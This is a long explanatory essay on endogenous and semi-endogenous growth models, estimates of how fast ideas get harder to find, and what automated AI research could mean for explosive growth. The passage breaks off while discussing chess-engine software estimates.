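# Economic growth models in which ideas produce ideas, and whether superintelligent AI would make growth explode

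## What ideas and research effort mean in growth models

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. Its modern models attribute lasting growth to new ideas, which can be anything from a chemical formula to a way of managing stock in a shop. In these models, a society produces ideas by putting people to work on research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask under what conditions growth would speed up, and keep speeding up without limit, if machines could do research too. I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. AI already does a little of this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists cases in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way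 of multiplying matrices and helped write the code of new AI systems.

### Growth rates, and how far capital goes

Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, meaning that each year's gain is proportional to the current level. If a quantity A starts at A₀ and grows at a rate of kA per year, it reaches A₀e^(kt) after t years. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate approximates the doubling time, so at 2 per cent income doubles about every 35 years and grows about twentyfold over 150 years.

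When economists say growth is speeding up, they mean that the percentage rate is rising, for example from 2 per cent a year to 4 and then to 10. Even steady growth of 2 per cent a year looks explosive on an ordinary chart, because 2 per cent of a large income is more money than 2 per cent of a small one.

To find out where the 2 per cent comes from, economists start with a production function, a rule that gives output from inputs. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow used one with two inputs, capital K (machines and buildings) and labour L, so output is Y = F(K, L). He assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. (This leaves out any resource in fixed supply, such as land.) In his model, people save a constant fraction of output and turn it into new capital, while the workforce grows at a constant rate n. More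 machines lead to more output, more saving and then more machines, but this feedback loop doesn't make growth explode.

In the special case Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3), with exponents chosen for illustration, giving every worker eight times as much machinery only doubles output per worker. Saving per worker is a fixed share of output per worker, so it also doubles, but equipping each newcomer to the workforce at the new standard takes eight times as much machinery. Capital per worker therefore settles at the level where saving is just enough to equip the newcomers. Total output then grows at n, the growth rate of the workforce, and output per worker stops growing. A higher saving rate raises the level of output per worker but not its long-run growth rate. With these exponents, doubling the saving rate eventually raises output per worker by about 41 per cent.

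Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee this outcome, which depends on how low the return to an extra machine eventually falls. Solow also described a case in which each extra machine adds less than the one before it, but always enough for capital to grow faster than the workforce, so output per worker rises forever. In the ordinary case the return falls very low, because the workforce cannot make full use of the extra machines.

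### Why ideas are different

Solow took technology as given from outside the model. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) made it part of the model, starting from a difference between designs and most other goods. Most goods, such as machines, are rival, meaning that while one firm uses a machine, another cannot. A design is nonrival, because any number of firms can use it at once without using it up. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy, which is a recipe for mixing salts and sugar into water to keep a child with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The salts and sugar are rival, but the recipe is nonrival.

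Somebody might object that a design always sits on a piece of paper or a disk, and that paper and disks are rival. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, deals with this by counting the copies of a blueprint among the ordinary inputs, where they cost next to nothing, and keeping the word "idea" for the information on them. Human skill falls on the other side of the line. As Romer points out, the ability to add comes with a body attached, the body can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. (A trained AI system is an awkward case for this division. The program is software, which Romer lists among nonrival goods, and copying it is cheap, but every running copy needs a computer of its own, and computers are rival.)

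From nonrivalry Romer derived the result on which the rest of the theory stands, by way of a thought experiment about copying a factory. Let A be the technology level, an index of the useful ideas found so far, and let X be the complete list of rival inputs, so that output is F(A, X). A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. It then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has trillions, a slip that leaves the ratios as they are.)

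Now the firm wants twice the output. It can put up an identical factory and hire another 100 workers, and it gets 4 million megabytes. Nobody has to design the drive again, since the same drawings serve both factories. So doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

Suppose that the firm had also put twice the engineering time into the design, 20,000 hours, and had come away with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories and workers can make. The two factories now turn out 6 million megabytes. The firm has doubled everything, engineering included, and output has tripled. More generally, as long as better knowledge is worth anything at all,

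F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The argument is close to pure logic, but it doesn't show how large the increasing returns are or how much work the next idea will take. In the example, twice the engineering produced a drive only one and a half times as good. The argument also requires X to include every rival input. A farmer who doubles workers and tractors on the same land will get less than twice the crop, and better ideas then have to make up the shortfall before they can raise anyone's income.

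The effect of increasing returns on growth is easiest to see in the simplest of Jones's models, where output is Y = A^σ L_Y. Here A is the stock of ideas, L_Y is the number of people making goods, and σ, which is positive, measures how strongly ideas raise output. Output per worker is A^σ, however many workers there are, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. One more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code of the first spreadsheet program could help every office worker. In Solow's model, growth per person stops because saving has to equip each new worker with capital, but a new worker can use all the existing ideas without any further saving.

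Because F has constant returns in X alone, a firm that pays every rival input the value of what it adds has no revenue left to pay for the engineering behind the design. In Romer's model, a patent gives the inventor the market power to charge more than the cost of production, and the profit pays for the research.

### How old ideas and research effort produce new ones

A patent stops other firms from making a product, but they can still read the patent and learn from it. In Romer's example, the inventor of a "wodget" learns from studying the design of a widget, and the widget's inventor cannot prevent this. An idea is therefore used both to make goods and to produce further ideas, and all researchers can use the whole stock of ideas for research at the same time.

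The idea production function puts this into a formula. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit the record of the industrial economies better, and a general form of the equation that came out of that work is now standard:

new ideas per year = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

"New ideas" here means the yearly increase in A. The two exponents are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort, and 1−β is their elasticity with respect to existing ideas.

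**Research productivity, δ,** is a constant equal to the number of ideas that one unit of effort produces when A equals 1.

Romer measured **research effort (R)** by counting only skilled people, leaving out equipment. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, measured R as the output that a society spends on research, which includes spending on laboratories as well as scientists. Once machines can do research, R has to combine people, machines and computing power, which raises the question of how well each can substitute for the others. Deciding what to count is difficult even for past research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, ask whether the research effort behind better chess programs includes only the few people building the leading ones or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow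 far faster than the broad one.

The parameter λ captures duplication among people doing research at the same time. Jones and Williams give the example of two researchers who, unknown to each other, make the same improvement in inkjet printing, so that their combined work yields only one idea. Firms also duplicate each other's work knowingly when they race for a patent. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields only 41 per cent more ideas per year. A hundred researchers working for one year will duplicate more work than one researcher working for a hundred years.

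**Difficulty, β,** reflects two opposing effects. Old ideas help people produce new ones. Romer compares an engineer today with one who had as many years of schooling a century ago, and today's engineer gets more done because she can draw on a hundred years of solved design problems. But people also tend to find the easy ideas first. Jones compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. The exponent 1−β is the net result. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β), so if β is above zero, constant research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth. The table holds research effort fixed while the technology level doubles.

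| β | New ideas per year | Percentage growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | double | stays the same |
| 0.5 | rise by 41% | falls by 29% |
| 1 | stay the same | halves |
| 3 | fall to a quarter | falls to an eighth |

The range in the table is realistic. Jones (2021) estimates that β is about 3 for the United States economy, assuming λ is 1, and about 0.2 for the density of computer chips.

Comparing such numbers takes care because β depends on how A is measured. Replacing A with its square, for example, would halve β even though nothing about research had changed. Erdil and colleagues admit that the right measure is often unclear. They suggest that the formula suits a measure of A if steady exponential growth in research effort should eventually bring steady exponential growth in that measure.

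### Returns to research

That test also leads to the most useful number in the theory. Suppose that research effort and the technology level each grow at a constant percentage rate, a situation that economists call balanced growth. The growth rate of A is δ R^λ A^(−β), and it can only stay constant if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). That requires

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A),

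and so A grows at λ/β times the rate of R. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. It is also a long-run elasticity: one per cent more research effort, kept up for good, eventually leaves A about r per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 2, for instance, r is 0.25, so research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year supports growth in A of 1 per cent a year. A lasting doubling of effort immediately raises the yearly flow of ideas by 41 per cent. But as the extra ideas raise A, new ideas become harder to find, and growth gradually returns to its old rate, with A eventually about 19 per cent above its former path. If β = 0, a higher A does not make new ideas harder to find, and r has no finite value. Romer's original equation is this case with λ = 1.

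### The same letters with other meanings

Notation varies across these works. Many economists write φ for 1−β, so a β of 3 is a φ of −2. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses φ for β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies the timing of an AI-driven explosion, uses E where others use R.

| Work | Its symbol | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, in 2004 | φ | 1−β |
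| Jones, in 2004 | λ | the factor by which inputs multiply in the copying argument |
| Erdil and colleagues | θ and I | δ and R |
| *GATE* | φ | β |
| *The Singularity Has a Distribution* | E | R |
| Aghion and colleagues | β | the automated share of tasks |
| Ord | L | R |
| Ord | r | 1+λ−β |
| Romer | r | the interest rate |
| Solow | r | capital per worker |

Ord's r is the one most likely to mislead, because he too attaches great importance to whether r is above 1. His r is 1+λ−β, the exponent on A when AI does all the research and its effective labour grows in proportion to A. As long as β is positive, 1+λ−β is above 1 exactly when λ/β is, but the two values usually differ. For software, *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4 and a φ of 0.32. Its φ is β, so λ/β is 1.25, while Ord's exponent would be 1.08. A reader who took that φ for 1−β would get a β of 0.68 and returns of 0.59, which is below 1 instead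 of above it.

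## Whether more research raises growth permanently

If a society permanently doubles its research effort and λ is 1, twice as many new ideas arrive each year, and the percentage growth rate of A doubles at once. Economists disagree about how long the faster growth lasts. It lasts forever in some models and fades over a few decades in others. In a third group, the outcome depends on whether the extra researchers improve existing products or develop additional ones. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, set out simple versions of all these models in one framework, where a fraction s of the workforce L does research, so R = sL.

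### Growth in proportion to the number of researchers

In Romer's model β is 0 and λ is 1, so the growth rate of A is δR, however large A is. If a hundred researchers can raise A by 1 per cent this year, the same number can still raise it by 1 per cent a century from now, when 1 per cent is a much larger increase. Doubling the number of researchers to two hundred would raise the growth rate to 2 per cent a year permanently.

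Aghion and Howitt reached the same result in 1992 with a different model of innovation. Romer's ideas are designs for new kinds of equipment, which firms use alongside the old kinds. In Aghion and Howitt's model, an innovation is a better version of an existing product, one rung further up a "quality ladder". Jones writes productivity as A = q^N, where N is the number of rungs climbed so far and each rung multiplies productivity by q, a number above 1. Twice as many researchers climb twice as many rungs a year, and because every rung raises productivity by the same percentage, the growth rate doubles.

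Economists call such models fully endogenous, because the long-run growth rate depends on choices people make within the model. In Romer's version, a government that subsidises research jobs raises the growth rate permanently. A fall in the interest rate does the same, because it makes the future profits from a design worth more today and so draws skilled people into research. Two identical countries that share their ideas and markets also grow faster than either would alone, because together they have twice as many researchers.

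This last property, the scale effect, was a problem because it implies that growth accelerates as research effort grows. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and β is 0, the growth rate of A also rises by 4 per cent a year, doubling about every 18 years. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would be growing at more than 14 per cent a year half a century later.

### Researchers multiplied and growth did not rise

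Growth did not rise as research expanded. Between 1950 and 1993, the fraction of American workers doing research and development tripled, to more than three quarters of 1 per cent (Jones 2002). In the major industrial economies, the number of research scientists and engineers rose several-fold within a few decades, while productivity growth stayed level or fell (Young 1998, *Growth without Scale Effects*). In 1995, Jones concluded that this record was inconsistent with the scale effect and proposed the modified equation with β above zero.

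The growth rate of A is δR^λ A^(−β). If R rises several times over and the growth rate does not rise, something else in the expression must have fallen. Jones's explanation is that A^(−β) fell, because ideas get harder to find as A rises. Alternatively, δ may have fallen, so that researchers achieve less for reasons unconnected with the stock of ideas. The economist Philip Trammell mentions two such proposals in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. Dinopoulos and Syropoulos suggested in 2007 that a larger population also puts more effort into rent-seeking (competing for existing wealth instead of creating more), and Patrick Collison suggested in 2019 that red tape and a changed culture have slowed researchers down. Neither proposal has attracted nearly as many growth theorists as the idea that β is positive.

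With β positive, the balanced growth condition gives the long-run growth rate:

g_A = λ g_R / β,

where g_A is the growth rate of A and g_R that of research effort. The economy tends towards this rate from either side. If A grows faster, A^(−β) falls more quickly than R^λ rises, and growth slows down. If A grows more slowly, R^λ wins and growth picks up. Since the fraction of people doing research can never exceed 100 per cent, research effort cannot outgrow the population forever (unless something other than people does the research), so in the long run g_R equals the population growth rate n. Economists call these models semi-endogenous. Growth still comes from research that people choose to do, but a larger research budget no longer changes the long-run rate.

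If λ = 1, β = 3.1 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, A grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 per cent a year. If research effort then doubles once and continues to grow at 4 per cent a year from the higher level, t years after the doubling A is (2 − e^(−0.04t))^(1/3.1) times what it would otherwise have been. This solution is exact because the equation implies that A^β rises by βδR^λ a year, which depends only on research effort. The last column of the table gives the same comparison for an economy with β = 0 and constant research effort, in which A grows at the same 1.3 per cent a year until the doubling.

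| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of A, β = 3.1 | Gain in A over its old path, β = 3.1 | Gain in A over its old path, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | none | none |
| 10 | 1.9% | 10% | 14% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 17% | 38% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 22% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 25% | 263% |

With β = 3.1, the gain approaches 25 per cent, because 2^(1/3.1) is 1.25, and the long-run growth rate does not change. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. After ten years, however, the two economies look much alike, so it would be hard to tell from a decade of data which model was right.

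How quickly the extra growth fades depends mainly on β. Jones considers an economy in which the growth rate of A starts at 2 per cent a year and eventually settles at 1 per cent. Half of the extra growth disappears after 14 years if β is 3, after 41 years if β is 1, and after 203 years if β is 0.2, his estimate for computer chips.

### The knife-edge objection

Romer's steady growth requires β to be exactly 0. Suppose that research effort is constant and A initially grows at 2 per cent a year. If β is 0.1, growth slows to 1.7 per cent after a century and to 0.7 per cent after a thousand years. If β is −0.1, growth accelerates until A reaches infinity after 500 years. Economists call this a knife-edge assumption because a small error on either side changes the long-run outcome completely. They want some reason to expect exactly that value.

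Romer wrote that unbounded growth was more like an assumption of his model than a result, and that only evidence could settle whether research opportunities were running out. He added that what happens at very large values of A matters little for his main question, which was how other variables affect the growth rate of A. The example above supports him if β is close to 0, because growth of 1.7 per cent after a hundred years is not very different from 2. But if β is 3, a century of constant research effort lowers growth from 2 per cent to 0.3. The estimates for the whole economy are therefore a bigger problem for Romer's model than the knife-edge.

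Defenders of Romer can point out that Jones's model also rests on a knife-edge assumption, because research effort grows exponentially only if population grows in exact proportion to its own size. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, so one can take it as given and ask what follows for income. He also argues that proportional growth is natural for living things, but not for ideas or machines, because cells and people reproduce. Some bacteria, for example, double in number every twenty minutes.

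The second answer explains why twice as many people have twice as many children, but not why the number of children per person should stay the same. By Jones's own account, population growth has been slowing in high- and middle-income countries since at least 1965. So the semi-endogenous model doesn't guarantee steady growth either. Its advantage is that its exponential growth comes from population, which statisticians can count, and the model makes a definite prediction when population growth slows.

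More skilled researchers might sustain growth without an increase in their number. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, people's skills grow exponentially as long as they spend a constant share of their time learning. Jones objects that this requires another exact condition: a child whose parents have twice the skill must learn twice as much in an hour at school. On a more ordinary view, each year of education makes a researcher about 5 per cent more productive. If everyone studies for twenty years, each researcher's productivity rises by a fixed factor but does not keep growing.

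Young complains instead that Jones's model removes the scale effect only by removing long-run growth. Without a growing population, new ideas become too expensive relative to what people can earn in production, so labour leaves research and growth stops. This prediction is unwelcome, which is no evidence against the model, but it gave theorists a motive to look for another explanation of why more researchers had not brought faster growth.

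### Research spread over more products

Young drew his explanation from the work of Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who published a large study of invention in merchant shipping in 1935. Gilfillan had noticed that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many ways at about the same time. James Watt was proud of the linkage that guided his steam engine's piston rod, but a 1901 book listed 20 ways to do the same job. Another book described 18 radically different methods of contraception. A larger market might therefore give people more kinds of contraceptive to choose from without any one kind improving faster.

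In Young's model, a firm has to pay for research before it can sell a product, and research costs rise steeply with the size of the improvement over the last version. The firm improves the product until another 1 per cent of quality would raise research costs and sales by the same percentage. This choice does not depend on the number of customers. If the population doubles, profits rise at first, which attracts new firms with new products until the extra profit is gone. The economy ends up with twice as many products and researchers, but each product has the same research behind it and improves at the same rate as before. Consumers gain once, from the greater variety. Likewise, when two identical countries open up to trade with each other, their people get more products to choose from but no faster growth, the opposite of Romer's result.

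Peretto, Dinopoulos and Thompson, and Howitt developed related models around the same time. Jones captures what they have in common with a model in which A is the productivity of each product line and its growth rate is proportional to research per product. That growth rate is δR/M, where M is the number of products. When M grows in proportion to the workforce, R/M is proportional to s, the fraction of people doing research. Population growth then no longer speeds up the growth of A, but a higher s permanently raises A's growth rate.

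The effect of doubling research effort therefore depends on how a society goes about it.

| Model | Fraction of people in research doubles | Population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Romer; Aghion and Howitt (β = 0) | growth rate of A doubles for good | growth rate of A doubles for good |
| Semi-endogenous (β > 0) | A rises to a higher path, long-run growth rate unchanged | A rises to a higher path, long-run growth rate unchanged |
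| Product variety, in Jones's simple version | growth rate of A doubles for good | more products, growth rate of A unchanged |

In Young's own model, research subsidies raise growth in fewer cases than the last row suggests. If the government refunds a fixed share of every firm's research costs, more firms enter with more products, but quality grows no faster. Only a subsidy that pays more for bigger improvements raises the growth rate.

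These models need two exact conditions where Romer's needed one. Suppose the number of products is L^k, where L is population. If k is less than 1, products grow more slowly than population, so research per product rises and the scale effect returns. If k is more than 1, research per product falls toward zero, and long-run growth comes only from the rising number of products, at a rate proportional to population growth. Even if k equals 1, β must be 0 within each product line, or growth there fades and only the growth from variety remains. Young accepts that his result is a knife-edge but denies that it is an extreme case, because greater variety could also weaken the incentive to improve quality, and a larger economy would then grow more slowly.

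The condition on k is easier to accept. If k is 0.9 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, research per product rises by only 0.1 per cent a year, and the growth rate takes about 700 years to double. The condition on β is harder to accept, because Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that β is above zero for a wide range of individual technologies, from chips to crops. Trammell doesn't think that this settles the matter. He repeats a 2025 reply by Aghion and others that entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes too difficult to improve and replace it with a new one that is still easy to improve. Research could then get harder for every product studied over decades, even while a constant research effort per product kept the whole economy growing.

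### Where American growth came from

If β is positive, long-run growth in income comes entirely from population growth. Jones calculates, however, that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of American growth since 1950. Income per person has risen by 2 per cent a year over that period, which he divides as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
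| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| People and capital moving to better uses | 0.3 |
| A larger fraction of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, through the number of researchers | 0.3 |

For most of the twentieth century, average schooling rose by slightly less than a year per decade. A year of school raises a worker's productivity by about 5 to 7 per cent, so schooling added about half a point a year to growth. The share of the population in work rose from about 55 to 62 per cent, mainly because more women took jobs. The 0.3 for better use of people and capital is Jones's rough estimate, based on research on the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans. Subtracting these contributions from 2 leaves 1 point a year for new ideas.

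Jones divides that percentage point between the last two rows by setting the returns to research at one third, the value that λ = 1 and β = 3 would give. For A to grow by 1 per cent a year, research effort must grow by 3 per cent. The workforce grew by about 1 per cent a year, so the fraction of workers in research must have grown by about 2 per cent a year.

Jones admits that he is estimating two unknowns from one number. If returns to research were one half, research effort would have needed to grow only 2 per cent a year, and population growth would account for half a percentage point of growth, a quarter of the total. The employment figures support his choice, since the research fraction tripled between 1950 and 1993, which is about 2.6 per cent a year. But official counts leave out much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm, and nobody knows how much of the research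 done in Germany, Japan or China to count towards American growth.

Four of the five sources of growth have a ceiling. Years of schooling cannot exceed a lifetime, and their average has already stopped rising, after doubling from about 7 years for Americans born in the 1880s to almost 14 for those born in the 1970s. The fraction of people in work and the fraction in research cannot exceed 100 per cent, and once every person and machine is in its best use, there is nothing more to gain from moving them. Only the 0.3 points from population growth can continue indefinitely. At 0.3 per cent a year, income takes about 230 years to double instead of 35.

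Jones does not say when this slowdown will come, and some of the limits are far away. If the share of workers in research kept growing by 2 per cent a year from 0.75 per cent, it would take about 130 years to reach 10 per cent. By the official count, fewer than 10 million people in the world work as researchers, and China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. Tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise income by 44 per cent, and a sevenfold increase would raise income by 91 per cent. Jones estimates that if half of either gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

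In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth in the number of researchers slowed from 4.1 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8 per cent a year between 2003 and 2018. If the lower rate lasts, long-run economic growth falls in the same proportion, by about a third. Fertility in the high-income countries as a group is already too low to keep their population from shrinking in the long run.

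If the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate, A approaches a fixed ceiling, even with β = 0. For example, suppose λ = 1 and A is growing at 1 per cent a year when research effort starts to fall by 1 per cent a year. With β = 3, A can rise to at most 1.59 times its starting level, and with β = 0 to at most 2.7 times. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero.

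### Automated research in the two kinds of model

If machines did research, population would no longer limit research effort. How much this matters depends on the growth model. Trammell writes that, as far as he knows, when effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) have used a growth model to predict the impact of advanced AI, they have almost always chosen the semi-endogenous one. His examples include work by Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson's reports on AI and growth, and his own survey with Anton Korinek. In the semi-endogenous model, a shortage of researchers holds growth back, so automating enough of research and production makes growth accelerate until output reaches infinity at a finite date.

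Trammell worries that this habit is partly due to chance. Jones, the model's best-known advocate, also happens to be interested in AI, and several of the forecasters happen to find the model convincing. Many growth theorists prefer the product-variety models. Trammell suspects that these theorists are overrepresented in the literature, because economists who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 have less reason to keep writing about it. But he is reluctant to dismiss a view that is still common in the field. His best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

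While working out what automation would do if the product-variety models were right, he found a strange implication that was missing from the literature. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, 10 on each. If the economy drops half the products, each remaining product gets 20 researchers and improves faster. Consumers lose some variety, but in these models a large enough quantity of the remaining goods makes up for it. The economy can then drop half the remaining products, and so on. Growth in what is left becomes super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising without limit, even though the number of researchers never changes. In almost all the models, an economy that cut its range of products fast enough could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time.

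The infinity depends on assuming, unrealistically, that the range of products can shrink smoothly towards zero and that researchers can switch between products instantly. Even without these assumptions, the model implies that concentrating research on fewer products would benefit society enormously. Any country, and perhaps any large firm or charity, could have done this at any time, yet none has discovered that it works. Trammell finds it hard to believe that they all missed such an opportunity, and sees two ways to avoid the implication while keeping the product-variety approach.

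One way to avoid the strange result is to assume that extra researchers on a single product soon become almost useless. Young's 1998 model does this, and it is the only model of its kind that avoids the result. In it, progress on a product depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Leaving out the model's constants, going from a thousand researchers to a million would speed up progress by only 36 per cent. Trammell considers a stricter version, in which no amount of research can improve the efficiency of making a given product by more than some maximum percentage a year. For example, perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

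Full automation would still make growth speed up under such a limit, because robots would build more robots at a rate that rose exponentially. If that rate started at 10 per cent a year and the limit on efficiency gains was 3 per cent a year, output growth would take about 23 years to reach 20 per cent and another 23 to reach 40. The growth rate would rise without bound, but output would be finite at every date, and the acceleration might be slow.

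The other possibility is that the world economy has always been extremely inefficient. Each entrepreneur needs a separate patent or trade secret to make a profit, so firms devote much of their research to slightly different versions of the same goods. If so, automated researchers that coordinated well enough to avoid this duplication could cause explosive growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not build anything. Trammell thinks this is much less plausible than the first possibility.

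The semi-endogenous model still has the stronger case. It explains why growth stayed level while research effort multiplied, using a single parameter that need not take an exact value and that studies of individual technologies find to be positive. It also doesn't imply that a society could grow infinitely rich by making fewer kinds of things. But the limit that Trammell describes is a problem for users of this model too. They normally treat λ as a constant. If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in research effort multiplies the flow of new ideas by a thousand. The evidence for that constant comes from research efforts that grew by a few per cent a year, so it is weak evidence of what a millionfold increase in a short time would do.

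## How fast ideas get harder to find

Theory does not fix the values of λ and β, so economists estimate them from the record of past research. Often the record is only good enough for their ratio, r. Taking logarithms of g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β) and asking how each side changes over time gives

growth rate of g_A = λ g_R − β g_A,

where g_R is again the growth rate of research effort. On a balanced path the left-hand side is zero, so r = g_A / g_R, and anyone can find r by dividing one growth rate by another.

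Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It requires measures of A and R from the same field, and it requires steady progress. When progress is slowing down, β g_A is larger than λ g_R, so the ratio overestimates r, and when progress is speeding up, the ratio underestimates it. The people and machines counted in R must also be responsible for all the growth in A. If another industry's inventions contributed to that growth, the ratio is too high.

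### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers the American economy as a whole, along with computer chips, four crops (corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat) and several areas of medicine, which were chosen because they had good records of both progress and research. It measures research effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't count as more research. For the whole economy, it divides investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

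They then divided the percentage growth rate of A by the number of researchers and called the result research productivity. In this report's notation, it is g_A/R, which equals δA^(−β) if λ is 1.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell almost everywhere they looked. The number of researchers needed to keep chip density doubling on schedule is now more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about 7 per cent a year. For seed yields it has fallen by about 5 per cent a year, and the medical cases are broadly similar. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Their slightly different method gave a β of 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32.

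β measures how much harder research becomes for each percentage point by which A rises. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but this doesn't by itself imply a higher β, because chips also improved very fast. Density that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. Dividing the 7 per cent annual fall in research productivity by that rate gives a β of 0.2.

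| | Growth of A per year | Growth of research effort per year | β, if λ = 1 | r | Research effort needed to keep up the pace after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 35% | 7% | 0.2 | about 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| Whole economy | 1.4% | 5.2% | 3.1 | about 0.3 | 8.6 times as much |

Chip makers need only 15 per cent more researchers after each doubling of chip density, but they need that increase every two years. Productivity in the whole economy takes about 49 years to double at 1.41 per cent a year, and each doubling requires a far larger increase in research. Crops look more like the economy than like chips. If yields rose by 2 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 5 per cent a year, β would be 2.5.

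### How far to trust these figures

The chip figure depends a lot on whose research is counted. In a January 2017 draft by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, the number of chip researchers had risen 75-fold instead of 18-fold, and research productivity was falling by 10 per cent a year instead of 7. Those figures would make β about 0.3 and r about 3.5. The blog Nintil notes that the trend looks far worse when the sample is only Intel, or Intel and its rival AMD, and asks whether ideas got harder to find or Intel got worse at finding them. If Intel got worse, δ in the equation would fall, and β could be smaller than it looks.

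Still, the published figure is near the middle of the range Bloom and colleagues obtained from different samples, and Intel's troubles cannot explain the result for wheat. The gap between the estimates for chips and for the whole economy also remains large under any of these choices.

A note in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series makes a more basic objection to measuring research productivity by the *percentage* gain per researcher. If chip density doubles every two years for forty years, it rises about a million-fold, and so does the absolute gain from one year's work. With 18 times as many researchers, each now adds nearly 60,000 times as much density as a researcher did at the start, so it seems odd to say their productivity has declined.

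I think the complaint is right about the word "harder" but doesn't affect the estimates of β. With a β of 0.2, a chip researcher's percentage gains shrink as chips improve, while the absolute gains grow. Growth theorists care about percentages because a given percentage rise in A brings a given percentage rise in income. Anyone who prefers absolute gains can calculate them from the same β.

For the economy as a whole, the greater difficulty is that nobody observes A directly. Economists infer its growth from total factor productivity growth, the growth in output left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour, so any error in measuring output, capital or labour ends up in A. One study of China put productivity growth at 3.6 per cent a year between 1978 and 2004, while another, using a different GDP series, put it at roughly zero. The estimate of r could therefore be sizeable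 or close to zero, depending on which study is used.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects older econometric studies, several of which measured ideas by counting patents. Their estimates of λ run from 0.10 to 0.85, and their estimates of 1−β from 0.02 to 1.44. That puts β between about 1 and −0.4, far below 3.1. A negative β means that ideas get easier to find. But patents are a poor measure of ideas, because a change in the law can multiply them without anyone having a new idea.

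Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the American figures show that research affects productivity at all. They took the same two series, added random shocks to the equation and found that the best fit had a β of 5.42 and a λ of 1.33. That gives an r of about 0.25, close to what Bloom and colleagues had found. But the standard errors, which measure how far an estimate would typically stray through chance alone, were about 2.5 for β and 0.8 for λ. The estimates were therefore too noisy to rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers does nothing.

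It is hard to estimate λ and β separately because productivity and research effort both rose fairly smoothly for 66 years. The correlation between productivity and research effort is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. A large λ with a large β therefore fits about as well as a small λ with a small β. The 67 yearly observations are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent ones.

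The estimate of the ratio r is better. Among the simulated reruns in which λ was positive, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. A reader who already believes that research drives productivity can therefore take r to be about 0.25 to 0.3, but this dataset contains little evidence for that belief. I mostly share it, since it's hard to see where better seeds and chips would come from if not from research. But it is a prior belief, and the precise-looking figure of 3.1 depends on it.

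### Chess engines and other software

Software is easier to study because its performance is easier to measure. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured R by the number of tests completed per day. For A, they converted gains in the program's chess rating into gains in efficiency, based on how much its rating rises when it runs on a faster computer. Doubling the computer's speed adds about 99 rating points.

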